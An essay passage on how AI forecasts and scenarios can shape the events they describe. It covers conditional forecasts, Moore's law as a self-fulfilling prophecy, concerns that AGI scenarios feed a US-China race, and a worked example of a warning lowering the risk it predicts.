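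Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have often ignored forecasts because a probability alone doesn't show how their choices would affect the outcome. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance doesn't know whether a new law would lower it to 10% or leave it at 20%. A scenario can help if its author writes one version with the law and one without, and explains where they diverge.

### Scenarios that change what they describe

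Published scenarios can affect the events they describe. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The chip industry adopted it as a timetable, and companies that fell behind expected to lose business. Gordon Moore himself said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". This was useful because suppliers and manufacturers could plan for the same dates.

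A scenario about AI could do harm by helping to bring about what it describes. Forecasts that AGI is near attract money and talent, which may bring it nearer. Richard Ngo worries that Plan A reinforces the idea of a race with China by discussing it so much, when it could instead argue that a country that loses control of its AI has won nothing. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, but that the team wanted to start from what policymakers in Washington already believe. Citrini's memo carries a similar risk. If lenders who read it refused to renew loans to software companies, some of those companies would default, as they do in the memo.

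A warning can also prevent what it describes. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if governments do nothing and a 10% chance if they act, and there is a 20% chance that they will act. The overall probability is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%

If publishing this figure raises the chance of action to 50%, the probability of disaster falls to 25%, so a forecast that was correct before publication becomes too high. An author who anticipates this could publish 25% instead, but the lower number might alarm fewer people and so prompt less action. Publishing the two conditional figures, 40% without action and 10% with it, avoids the problem because they stay the same however many governments respond.
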